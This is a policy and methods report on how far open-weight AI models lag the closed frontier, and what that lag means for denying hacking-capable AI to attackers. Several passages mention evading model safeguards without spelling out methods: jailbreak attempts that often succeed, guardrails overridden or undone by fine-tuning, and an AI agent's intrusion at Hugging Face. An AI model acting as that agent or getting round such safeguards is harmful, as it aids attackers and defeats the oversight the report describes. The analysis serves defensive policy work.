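# How far open-weight AI models trail the closed frontier, and what the lag means for keeping AI from attackers

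## Open-weight models, closed models and the idea of denying AI to attackers

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the weights, for anyone to download. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and people can use it only through a service, such as a chatbot or a paid programming interface (API), run by the developer or a partner company. The most capable models have mostly been closed. Analysts estimate that open-weight models have trailed them since 2023 by anywhere from two months to a year or more. This lag now matters for security policy because one way to protect computer networks from attackers who use AI is to deny them the most capable models, which a developer can do only while the weights stay private.

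### What weights are and what publishing them allows

A language model converts text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them many times to predict the next piece of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open release, they determine how the model prioritises different parts of its input. Training adjusts the weights over enormous quantities of text until the predictions are good. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that include its weights.

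A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained model and pays only for computers powerful enough to run it.

Developers can give outsiders increasing degrees of access to a model. They can keep it entirely inside the company, offer it in an app, let customers' software call it through an API, or let customers fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose while the weights stay with the developer. Open-weight release goes further by making the weights downloadable. A few developers also publish their training data and code, but most do not, so "open source" is usually the wrong name. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and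 none of them came with the information about training data required by the standard definition of open source. Some also carry licences that restrict use. These distinctions matter little for the question of attackers, since a criminal can ignore a licence, so "open-weight" here means any model with downloadable weights.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it privately. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, lists several benefits of open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* No data goes back to the provider, users pay only for computing, and the provider cannot change or discontinue the model they use. Hospitals and banks value the confidentiality. NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, pointed out in 2024 that running models privately also limits anyone's ability to monitor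 misuse.

Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, for instance on a language that its developer neglected, and pass copies on. Moonshot had a commercial reason to let others run its model. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, it stopped taking new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand, and Krywko (2026) explained in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other organisations serve the model on their own computers. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The Chinese technology column 字母榜 reported in *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026) that several American hosting companies, including Fireworks AI and Together AI, soon announced that they were running the model.

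### What the developer of a closed model keeps

Every request to a closed model passes through computers that the developer or its partner controls, and most safeguards against misuse depend on this. The developer can monitor conversations for signs that someone is preparing an attack. It can run classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. It can also ask customers who they are and close the account of anyone it catches misusing the model. When somebody finds a way around these measures, the developer can install a fix for every user at once.

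A closed model can also be withdrawn. In June 2026 the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, The Straits Times reported a month later. It could do so because the models ran in places that a government could reach. No government could have done the same to Kimi K3 after 27 July.

These controls are imperfect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filters require extra computing and miss some attacks, and attempts to talk models out of their restrictions still succeed at a high rate. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that customers can sometimes override a closed model's guardrails by fine-tuning it through the API. Attackers could also steal the weights. The safety report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft up to December 2025, but expressed doubt that AI data centres could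 hold off the most sophisticated attackers. A stolen model would be worse than a published one in one respect, because nobody would have prepared it for release. Even imperfect controls hinder attackers, who must keep evading detection on a closed service and can lose access at any moment.

Publishing a model's weights permanently ends the developer's control over who uses it and how. Hugging Face or GitHub can delete the model's page, which puts off casual users, but neither can delete the copies people have already made, and anyone with a copy can post it elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it. Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model at any time but can't reverse the decision. Their framework deserves some attention on this point because Z.ai, one of the two organisations behind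 it, publishes leading open-weight models itself.

The argument is a little weaker for large models. NTIA noted that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can receive legal demands to take a model down. Such a demand might make a model with trillions of parameters harder to rent, but it would not stop a well-funded group from running the model on its own machines.

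The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to do its safety work before release. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first had vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access through an API, and released the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. A developer can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

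### Who publishes leading weights

OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and then released no more for six years. Meta was the main source of leading open weights in 2023 and 2024. Its largest Llama model of that period, Llama 3.1 405B, came out in July 2024.

Chinese companies took the lead in open-weight models in 2025. In January, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's closed model o1 on several benchmarks (standardised tests of AI models). By August, Alibaba's Qwen was the top-ranked open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a widely used ranking. OpenAI returned to open weights that month with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. In the spring and summer of 2026, DeepSeek-V4 (in preview), Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out within about three months of one another.

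Mozilla found a similar pattern in usage. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's figures leave out direct use of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so they overstate the open models' share of all use, but they are better evidence of which open models people choose.

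The leading models of December 2026 fit the same pattern, with the addition of an American open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared them on 3 December using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a single score that the benchmarking company designed for comparing models over time. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 led the publicly available models with 368. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337, whose weights Moonshot had published on Hugging Face in early November. The best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo with 323, released two days earlier. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with two other current closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and with open-weight rivals that included GLM-5.3 and Large 4, from the French company Mistral.

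Several companies in at least three countries now release the weights of models near the frontier, meaning the best score that any publicly available model has reached by a given date. No single company or government controls all of these releases.

### Two ways to defend against attackers who use AI

Suppose that a model can find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. A defender can respond in two broad ways.

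The first is denial, which means preventing attackers from obtaining unrestricted AI above some level of capability. Unrestricted AI is a model that its user can run without refusals, monitoring or the risk of being cut off. An attacker who has only a closed model, with its filters and account bans, does not have unrestricted AI, even if the model is very capable. Denial requires developers to keep dangerous models closed, guard their weights against theft and make their safeguards hard to bypass. It may also require governments to slow down companies that would otherwise publish equivalent models.

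The second is to stay more capable than the attackers. This approach assumes that attackers will get strong AI sooner or later, so defenders need to have better AI, or have it earlier, and use it to find and fix weaknesses first. A defender can pursue both approaches at once, but they conflict over open weights because defenders use open-weight models too.

In the summer of 2026, while Hugging Face was investigating an intrusion by an AI agent, safety restrictions stopped some closed tools from helping to examine the evidence. The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, analysed more than 17,000 of the agent's actions and contained the intrusion. An industry alliance that includes Nvidia and Microsoft has since used the case to argue that defenders need strong models they can run, inspect and modify locally. The case supports that argument, but part of the problem was that the closed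 tools did not distinguish investigators from intruders. A provider could have solved that part without publishing its model's weights, by vetting Hugging Face's staff in advance and lifting the restrictions for them.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, thinks this is overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both positions appear in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If Papadatos is right, giving both sides the same model favours the attacker, at least for a while. Delangue's point is strongest when one defender's fix protects everyone, as when the maker of a widely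 used program repairs it and the update installs itself.

Governments have so far not restricted model weights. In July 2024 NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compared restriction with two alternatives: monitoring the field while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It advised the US government against restricting the wide availability of weights at that stage. The argument returned in late July 2026 over Kimi K3, when an initial 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, urged Washington not to limit open-weight models prematurely. OpenAI and Google signed within days, but Anthropic had not signed by 27 July. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never called for a general ban and that ordinary open models have public value, but said the strongest models can hardly keep their guardrails once they are open.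 He wanted safety tests for all powerful models, limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and action against industrial-scale distillation. Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's outputs, lets a company learn from a closed model without seeing its weights. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it.

### Why the lag matters to denial

Developers can withhold a capability that exists only in closed models, but nobody can withhold it once it exists in published weights. The lag is the number of months between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it.

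The lag limits how long denial can work. When a closed model first reaches a dangerous level of hacking skill, its developer can decide who uses that skill, and attackers have to beat the safeguards or steal the weights. Once an open-weight model reaches the same level, nobody can control who uses that skill. AISI describes the interval as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed systems. One company can end it by publishing an open-weight model at that level, even if all the others hold back, so the spread of publishers across countries is a serious problem for this strategy. Moonshot's removal of hacking data may lengthen the lag in hacking skill, but only for its own model, and only to the extent that nobody restores the skill afterwards.

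The lag is easy to confuse with the capability gap, which is the difference in score between the best closed and the best open-weight model on a given date. Suppose a closed model scores 50 out of 100 on a test of hacking skill in January. In July, a new closed model scores 80 and a new open-weight model scores 50. The lag is six months, because closed models reached 50 in January, and the capability gap is 30 points. If the new closed model had scored only 55, the lag would still be six months, but the gap would be 5 points.

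The lag matters to defenders who rely on denial, because it is how long a new capability will stay out of attackers' reach. Defenders who mean to stay ahead care more about the gap, which is how much better the best available model is than the attacker's. In the second version of the example, a six-month lead gives the defender very little advantage, because July's closed model can do hardly anything that the open one cannot.

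Raschka's figures for 3 December 2026 give a real example. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 31 points below Claude Fable 5.2, and a closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Ergo scored 45 points below Fable, and a closed model had first reached its score 177 days earlier. Ergo's lag in days was nearly twice Kimi's, but its gap in points was only about 45% larger. Both measures cover only publicly available models, and Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private ones.

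Besides comparing scores, analysts estimate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and look at how long open developers take to train models with as much compute as closed ones. This lag can differ from the lag in scores because a company may reach the same result with less compute.

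## How a lag in months is calculated

To calculate a lag, an analyst needs a score for each model, the date each one came out, and a rule for pairing an open-weight model with an earlier closed one. The dates are mostly a matter of record, but the analyst chooses the scores and the rule, and those choices can change the answer a lot. In May and June 2026, two analyses of the same open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced lags of about eight months and about two months.

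### Matching an open release to an earlier closed model

The simplest procedure takes an open model's score, S, and the day its weights became public, D, then finds the earliest day, T, on which any closed model had scored S or higher. The lag is D − T. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses this formula, and Raschka followed the same steps for the December 2026 figures given above. For example, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The first closed model with an equal or higher score, Claude Fable 5.1, had come out 64 days earlier, so Kimi's lag at release was 64 days.

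This rule still leaves some choices open, including which date to use, because companies sometimes sell access to a model before they publish its weights. Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3 by 20 July 2026, when *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported that AISI was waiting for the weights before testing it. Raschka counts from the day the weights are published. That is the right date for a question about attackers, because until then Moonshot could still refuse a customer access.

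Another choice is which open models to include. yaroslavvb counts an open model only if it beat every open model before it, which leaves 23 of 324. Raschka also includes other major releases. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available and better, so Ergo's lag is that of the best American open model, not the best open model overall.

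The calculated lag also depends on the index. yaroslavvb scores every model since 2023 on one version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, whose tests are hard enough for 2026 models. Early models score very low on it, and their order is close to random. The index ranked the small model Solar Mini above several stronger open models of early 2024, and yaroslavvb had to remove Solar Mini by hand. Raschka avoided the Intelligence Index because its tests change between versions, and used the Progress Index instead. The post *How far do open weights trail the frontier* applies release matching to a third index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, and gets a noticeably different curve from the one based on Artificial Analysis.

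Government testers often use a looser version of release matching, in which they name the closed model that performs most like the open one and report how much older it is. According to Clark, AISI found that on 70 tests of narrow hacking skills, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out three months apart, so its lag was a range.

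### Timing each score level on each benchmark

Analysts can also calculate the lag one benchmark at a time, without an overall score. They choose a series of score levels, say every five percentage points, and note when the first closed model and the first open model reached each one. The lag for that level is the time between the two dates. Averaging over many levels and benchmarks gives an overall lag.

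For example, OpenAI released the closed model o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released the open model R1 on 20 January 2025. For any level that o1-preview was the first closed model to pass and R1 the first open one, the lag is 130 days. Release matching can give the same result, as it does in Raschka's 130-day lag for R1.

Few benchmarks include every model. If the open model that would have reached a level first was never tested, a later one is counted instead and the calculated lag is too long. For each level, the analyst has to judge whether an untested model probably reached it earlier, and discard the doubtful cases. The first model to reach a level is also often one that got a lucky score. Most benchmarks include more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to reach a level early by luck, which makes the lag look slightly longer than it is.

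The lag is harder to calculate for levels that no open model has reached yet. Suppose closed models reach 40% on a test in January 2025, 60% in September 2025 and 80% in June 2026. Open models reach 40% in July 2025 and 60% in March 2026, but none has reached 80% by December 2026. The first two lags are six months each. The third is at least six months and will keep growing until an open model reaches 80%.

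Leaving out the unfinished levels can create a false trend. Suppose the analyst plots each lag at the date of the closed model. For a level that closed models first reached in September 2026, a lag can appear on the December chart only if an open model caught up within three months. Slower cases are missing because open models haven't caught up yet. The chart will therefore show the lag shrinking in recent months even if nothing has changed.

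The usual fix is to plot each lag at the date of the open model. Every level that an open model crossed in March 2026, for example, then has a known lag, so March 2026 can be compared fairly with March 2025. But this lag only measures the age of the capabilities that open models are reaching now. Someone trying to keep a new capability from attackers would rather know how long it will stay closed. Release matching has the same limitation. No lag can be calculated yet for any score between those of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2.

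### Putting many tests on one scale

The measured gap between two models often varies by benchmark. CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both models scored 96% on the maths contest PUMaC 2024, so that contest alone would show no lag. On PortBench, a test of rewriting a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%.

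To combine such results, CAISI uses an approach based on item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing. IRT estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time, from the record of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

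p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability θ equals a task's difficulty δ succeeds half the time. If θ is 1 higher than δ, the model succeeds about 73% of the time, and if θ is 2 lower, about 12%. CAISI chooses the values of θ and δ that best fit the whole grid of results. A task that only strong models solve gets a high δ, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high θ.

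The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The odds of solving a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels, so the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂). A given difference in capability therefore multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task.

CAISI then rescales θ into larger numbers, which it calls Elo scores after the chess rating system. On CAISI's scale, 200 points triple the odds, so 400 points should multiply them by nine. In the chess system, 400 points multiply the odds by exactly ten and 200 points by 3.16. The small mismatch probably comes from rounding.

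DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high as DeepSeek's (10 to the power of 460/400), or about 12 times with CAISI's rounded factor of three. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves 50% of the time, and about 60% of the time on one that DeepSeek solves 10% of the time. Each score has a margin of 28 points either way, so the true odds ratio could plausibly be between 11 and 18 if the two errors are independent.

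The factor of 14 applies to one task at a time, and the odds ratio calculated from overall benchmark scores is smaller. On PortBench, scores of 78% and 44% give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The ratio is probably smaller because a benchmark mixes tasks of very different difficulty. Both models solve the easiest tasks and fail the hardest, which brings their averages closer together.

To convert the 460-point capability gap into months, CAISI plots the scores of the best US and Chinese models against their release dates, fits a straight line to each group by least squares, and measures how far apart the lines are in time. A fitted line is less sensitive than release matching to one unusually good or bad model, but it assumes that each side improves at a steady rate. Under that assumption, the lag is roughly the gap in points divided by the points the US line gains per month, so a 460-point gap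 and an eight-month lag would imply a gain of nearly 60 points a month. CAISI also reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier, so both methods give a similar lag here.

The result also depends on how much each test counts. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on each of the three maths tests, but 46% on the only abstract reasoning test, where GPT-5.5 scored 79%. The three maths tests together count as much as that one test. If CAISI had weighted every test equally, DeepSeek would probably have looked closer to the frontier. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which at least rules out picking them to suit a conclusion.

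Epoch AI uses a related method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes a statistical model similar to IRT. CAISI estimates the difficulty of each task, while Epoch AI assigns one difficulty to each benchmark as a whole, according to its *Methodology*. This lets Epoch AI compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

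ECI points have no meaning on their own. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 for convenience. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the METR time horizon, a measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete. Points on CAISI's scale are much smaller, so ECI and CAISI points are not directly comparable.

### An example: Kimi K2.6

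Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.60, the highest ECI score of any open-weight model in Epoch's May 2026 table. These are the closed models that matter for the match:

| Closed model | ECI score | Release date | Days before Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 7 August 2025 | 256 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.21 | 7 October 2025 | 195 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.45 | 18 November 2025 | 153 |
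| GPT-5.2 | 153.72 | 11 December 2025 | 130 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.19 | 11 December 2025 | 130 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 150.94 | 17 December 2025 | 124 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.89 | 5 February 2026 | 74 |

GPT-5 scored lower than Kimi K2.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to reach Kimi's score of 151.60, so release matching gives a lag of 153 days, or five months. GPT-5.2 also scored higher than Kimi, but it came out after Gemini 3 Pro, so it doesn't affect the lag.

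The lag depends on which closed model Kimi is compared with. The most recent record-holder that Kimi beat is GPT-5 Pro, and counting from its release gives a lag of 195 days, instead of 256 days from GPT-5. Government testers roughly use the closed model with the nearest score, which is Gemini 3 Flash and gives a lag of 124 days. That figure is misleading, because Gemini 3 Flash is one of Google's smaller models and Gemini 3 Pro had passed the same level a month earlier.

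Threshold crossing gives a longer lag from the same data. Kimi K2.6 was the first open-weight model in the table to reach either 150 or 151. It did so 256 days after GPT-5 reached 150 and 153 days after Gemini 3 Pro passed 151, an average lag of about 205 days. Release matching counts only the highest level a new model reaches, so it leaves out the longer wait for the levels below.

A small difference in score can also change the calculated lag by almost two months. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.5, scored 148.22 when it came out on 27 January 2026. The first closed model to score at least that high was GPT-5, 173 days earlier. OpenAI's o3-pro had scored 148.13 in June 2025, so if Kimi K2.5 had scored a tenth of a point lower, its lag would have been 231 days. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.5 runs from about 145 to 155, so a tenth of a point is well within the noise.

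### Allowing for noise: Epoch's day-by-day method

Epoch's May 2026 estimate deals with this noise. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch takes the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far. It then finds the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better than that open model, and counts the days since. The estimate is the average of these daily lags.

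To decide what counts as significantly better, Epoch uses bootstrap samples. It draws benchmark scores at random from its full collection, putting each one back, until it has a new collection in which some scores appear several times and others not at all. It then refits the index to the new collection, and repeats the process many times. If the open model beats an earlier leader in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch treats it as having caught up with that leader.

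This rule favours the open model, which can score lower and still count as level if the data leave a reasonable chance that it is really as good. Epoch also reports the average lag under a stricter rule, which requires the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's. That lag is six months instead of four.

The two rules suit different purposes. The 5% rule suits someone who wants to avoid claiming a lead that may not exist, but it makes the lag look shorter when the evidence is weaker. If an open model has taken only a few tests, its score varies more between samples, and it will more often beat a leader that is really better. Under the stricter rule, noise can move the match in either direction, as it nearly did with Kimi K2.5. A defender deciding how much time is left would do better to plan around the four-month figure, because overestimating the time is the worse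 mistake.

For Kimi K2.6, the stricter rule gives almost the same answer as release matching. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on 18 November 2025, so Kimi would last have beaten the leader on 17 November, 154 days before its own release. Under the 5% rule, the lag depends on which later leaders Kimi beats often enough. If it passes the test against Gemini 3 Pro but not against the GPT-5.2 models, the lag runs from 10 December, the day before they came out, and is 131 days. If it also passes against GPT-5.2 Pro, the lag runs from 4 February 2026, the day before the next leaders came out, and is 75 days. Epoch's table gives an interval for each model but not the paired samples needed to tell which lag is correct.

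For its earlier estimate, from October 2025, Epoch AI drew one line for the best closed score over time and another for the best open score, then averaged the time between them across all the score levels they shared. It treated insignificant differences as ties, so DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, counted as having caught up with GPT-4, with 126, after about 14 months. That method gave an average lag of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. Epoch describes its newer figure of four months as slightly larger. The comparison is rough, because the earlier method averages over score levels and the newer one over days, and the difference is small compared with the width of the earlier estimate's interval.

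Missing scores can make the lag look longer or shorter than it is. Epoch can rate only models with enough public test results. In October 2025 it could not yet score the open models gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, and warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was. DeepSeek V4 Pro had no ECI score in the May 2026 table, a month after its release. Unreleased closed models are also missing, which makes the lag look shorter.

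### Lag at release and lag today

An open model's lag is shortest on the day the model is released, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Raschka gives both the lag at release and a later lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, though neither it nor the closed model had changed. Ergo's two figures, 175 and 177 days, were close only because it had been out for two days.

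The lag rises steadily between open-weight releases and drops suddenly when a better open-weight model is released. Release matching on Epoch's scores puts the best open-weight model 173 days behind when Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026 and 255 days behind by 19 April. Kimi K2.6 cut the lag to 153 days the next day, and by 28 May it was back up to 191. Estimates made on 19 and 20 April would have differed by more than three months. Epoch's daily average smooths out these jumps, but it also counts the days between releases, so it will normally be longer than a lag calculated by the same rule only on release days.

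The lag at release measures how long closed developers had sole control of a capability before anyone could download it, which is the time defenders had to prepare. The lag today is the age of the best freely available capability, and it matters more for working out what an attacker could be running now.

### Comparing countries instead of open and closed models

Some studies cited as measurements of the open–closed lag compare the United States with China. CAISI's eight-month estimate is one of them, since its trend lines track the best American and the best Chinese models. In a separate assessment, CAISI (2026) measured GLM-5.2 against the US frontier and found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

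A closed Chinese model, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, can shorten China's lag but not the open-weight lag, and an open American model can do the reverse. In the summer of 2024, Epoch rated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the open-weight lag disappeared for a few weeks while China's lag was unaffected.

The choice of which models to compare can greatly change the average lag, even on the same index. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That is twice the 3.5-month average it found for open-weight models up to October 2025, though the two figures may also differ in the dates they cover and how Epoch handled noise. Since 2025 the best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese, so the two comparisons now usually involve the same models. They would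 again involve different models if Ergo's successors overtook Kimi, or if Moonshot and DeepSeek stopped publishing their best weights.

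## Estimates from public benchmarks, 2023 to 2026

Most estimates of the open-weight lag come from public benchmarks, tests whose questions anyone can read. Epoch AI put the lag at about a year in 2024, and most later estimates fall between two and six months. Open-weight models got closer to the frontier in that time, but analysts also changed their tests and their rules for matching open models to closed ones, so the drop in the estimates probably overstates how much the lag shrank.

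### Epoch AI's 2024 study

In November 2024, Epoch AI reported on hundreds of notable models released since 2018, comparing open and closed models on standard tests of maths, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Ben Cottier, who led the work, told TIME that the best open model was on a par with closed ones, "but with a lag of about one year". According to *Beyond the Binary*, the study found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

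The study's best-known case was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, about 16 months after the first version of GPT-4, which it matched. Epoch's later index seems to contradict this 16-month lag. On that index, Llama scored 128 and the best closed model of the day, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 130, a difference too small for Epoch to count. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had come out only 33 days before Llama.

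Both findings can be right. Open developers needed 16 months to match GPT-4, but closed models improved slowly after its release, from 126 points in March 2023 to 130 in June 2024. An open model that matched GPT-4 therefore nearly matched the best closed models of mid-2024 as well.

Meta's Llama 4, which many people in 2024 expected to shrink the lag further, came out in April 2025. Its larger version scored 133.5 on Epoch's index, below the 136.2 of a DeepSeek model released 12 days earlier. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies did most of the catching up after that.

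### Epoch AI's index, 2023 to 2026

On 30 October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, which its headline rounds down to three. The average capability gap was 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), about the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The 90% interval for that gap was 0 to 14 points, so it was much less certain than the headline suggests.

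The average lag is short partly because Epoch averaged over score levels. Open models took a long time to reach GPT-4's level, but that wait covers only a few points on the index, so it has little weight in the average. Closed models gained 20 points between June 2024 and August 2025, and open models followed quickly through most of that range. An average over days would have given more weight to 2023 and early 2024 and would probably have been longer.

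For 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). The gap was about 9.5 points for most of March, when GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7 and Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2. Kimi K2.6 cut it to 6 points on 20 April, and three days later GPT-5.5 Pro widened it to nearly 8.

The four-month lag and the 8-point gap don't quite match, because the four months reflect Epoch's lenient 5% rule and the 8 points include no such allowance. Epoch compares 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an improvement that took OpenAI eight and a half months. The six-month lag that Epoch calculates under its stricter rule is a better match for the 8-point gap.

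Other estimates from about the same time are also closer to six months than four. In May 2026, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects and strongly supports open models, said the gap was holding steady at about six months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on nine public benchmarks and a longer lag on private tests.

Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that it published in September 2026. The test uses 60 photos from three IKEA furniture builds. Epoch's *Open-weight models* reports that scores on it rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. One narrow test deserves less weight than an index, but this result suggests that open developers catch up more slowly on skills that get less attention than coding.

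### The series built on Artificial Analysis scores

Scores from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis show the steepest fall in the lag. Using its Intelligence Index as it stood on 17 June 2026, yaroslavvb found that the lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus. It then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. The shortest lag was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The best open model in the June 2026 index, GLM-5.2, matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while Claude Fable 5, the best closed model, scored 60.

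That fall barely appears when the lag is averaged across individual benchmarks. In June, Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extended the fall in a straight line and found that the lag would reach zero on the date in the paper's half-joking title, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. Dborin then repeated the calculation separately for 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis publishes and averaged the lags for each month. The average was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period.

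Coding explains much of the difference. The lag on the coding benchmark fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the others grew moderately. These figures are consistent if the average is a simple mean. With 18 benchmarks, a fall of 13 or 14 months on one lowers the mean by about three quarters of a month, which a rise of about 0.8 months on each of the other 17 would cancel.

Dborin's flat average describes general capability better than the falling line does. It is less reassuring about attackers, because finding and exploiting software flaws depends heavily on programming, and coding makes up only one eighteenth of the average. Direct tests of hacking skill are better evidence about attackers than either calculation.

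On 3 December, Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind the closed frontier.

### Raschka's figures for December 2026

Artificial Analysis estimates the Progress Index, which Raschka used, with item response theory, so that models from different years share one scale. These are the lags on the day each model's weights came out:

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at release | Closed model released at the start of the lag |
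|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 71 days | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | o1-preview |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 95 days | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

Raschka names the matching closed model for the two newest releases. For the other three, the table lists the closed model that came out earlier by the length of the lag.

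Excluding Ergo, which was not the best open-weight model when it came out, the lags average 90 days and show no steady trend. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the shortest lag, but Llama 3.1 405B, released more than two years earlier, was only a week further behind. Four releases are too few to rule out a slow change in either direction. These lags are measured at release, so they are not directly comparable with Epoch's daily averages.

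### Mozilla's estimate, and how to turn months into a ratio

The closed model's advantage depends on the lag and on how fast closed models are improving. Mozilla estimated both in September 2026 with data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Mozilla found that open-weight models lagged by 4.4 months, and that the best closed model could therefore handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model could.

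The ratio follows from the lag and the doubling time. Suppose the best closed model's time horizon doubles every T months. If H is its horizon today, its horizon L months ago was H × 2^(−L/T). An open-weight model with a lag of L months has that older horizon now. Dividing today's horizon by the older one gives

ratio = 2^(L/T).

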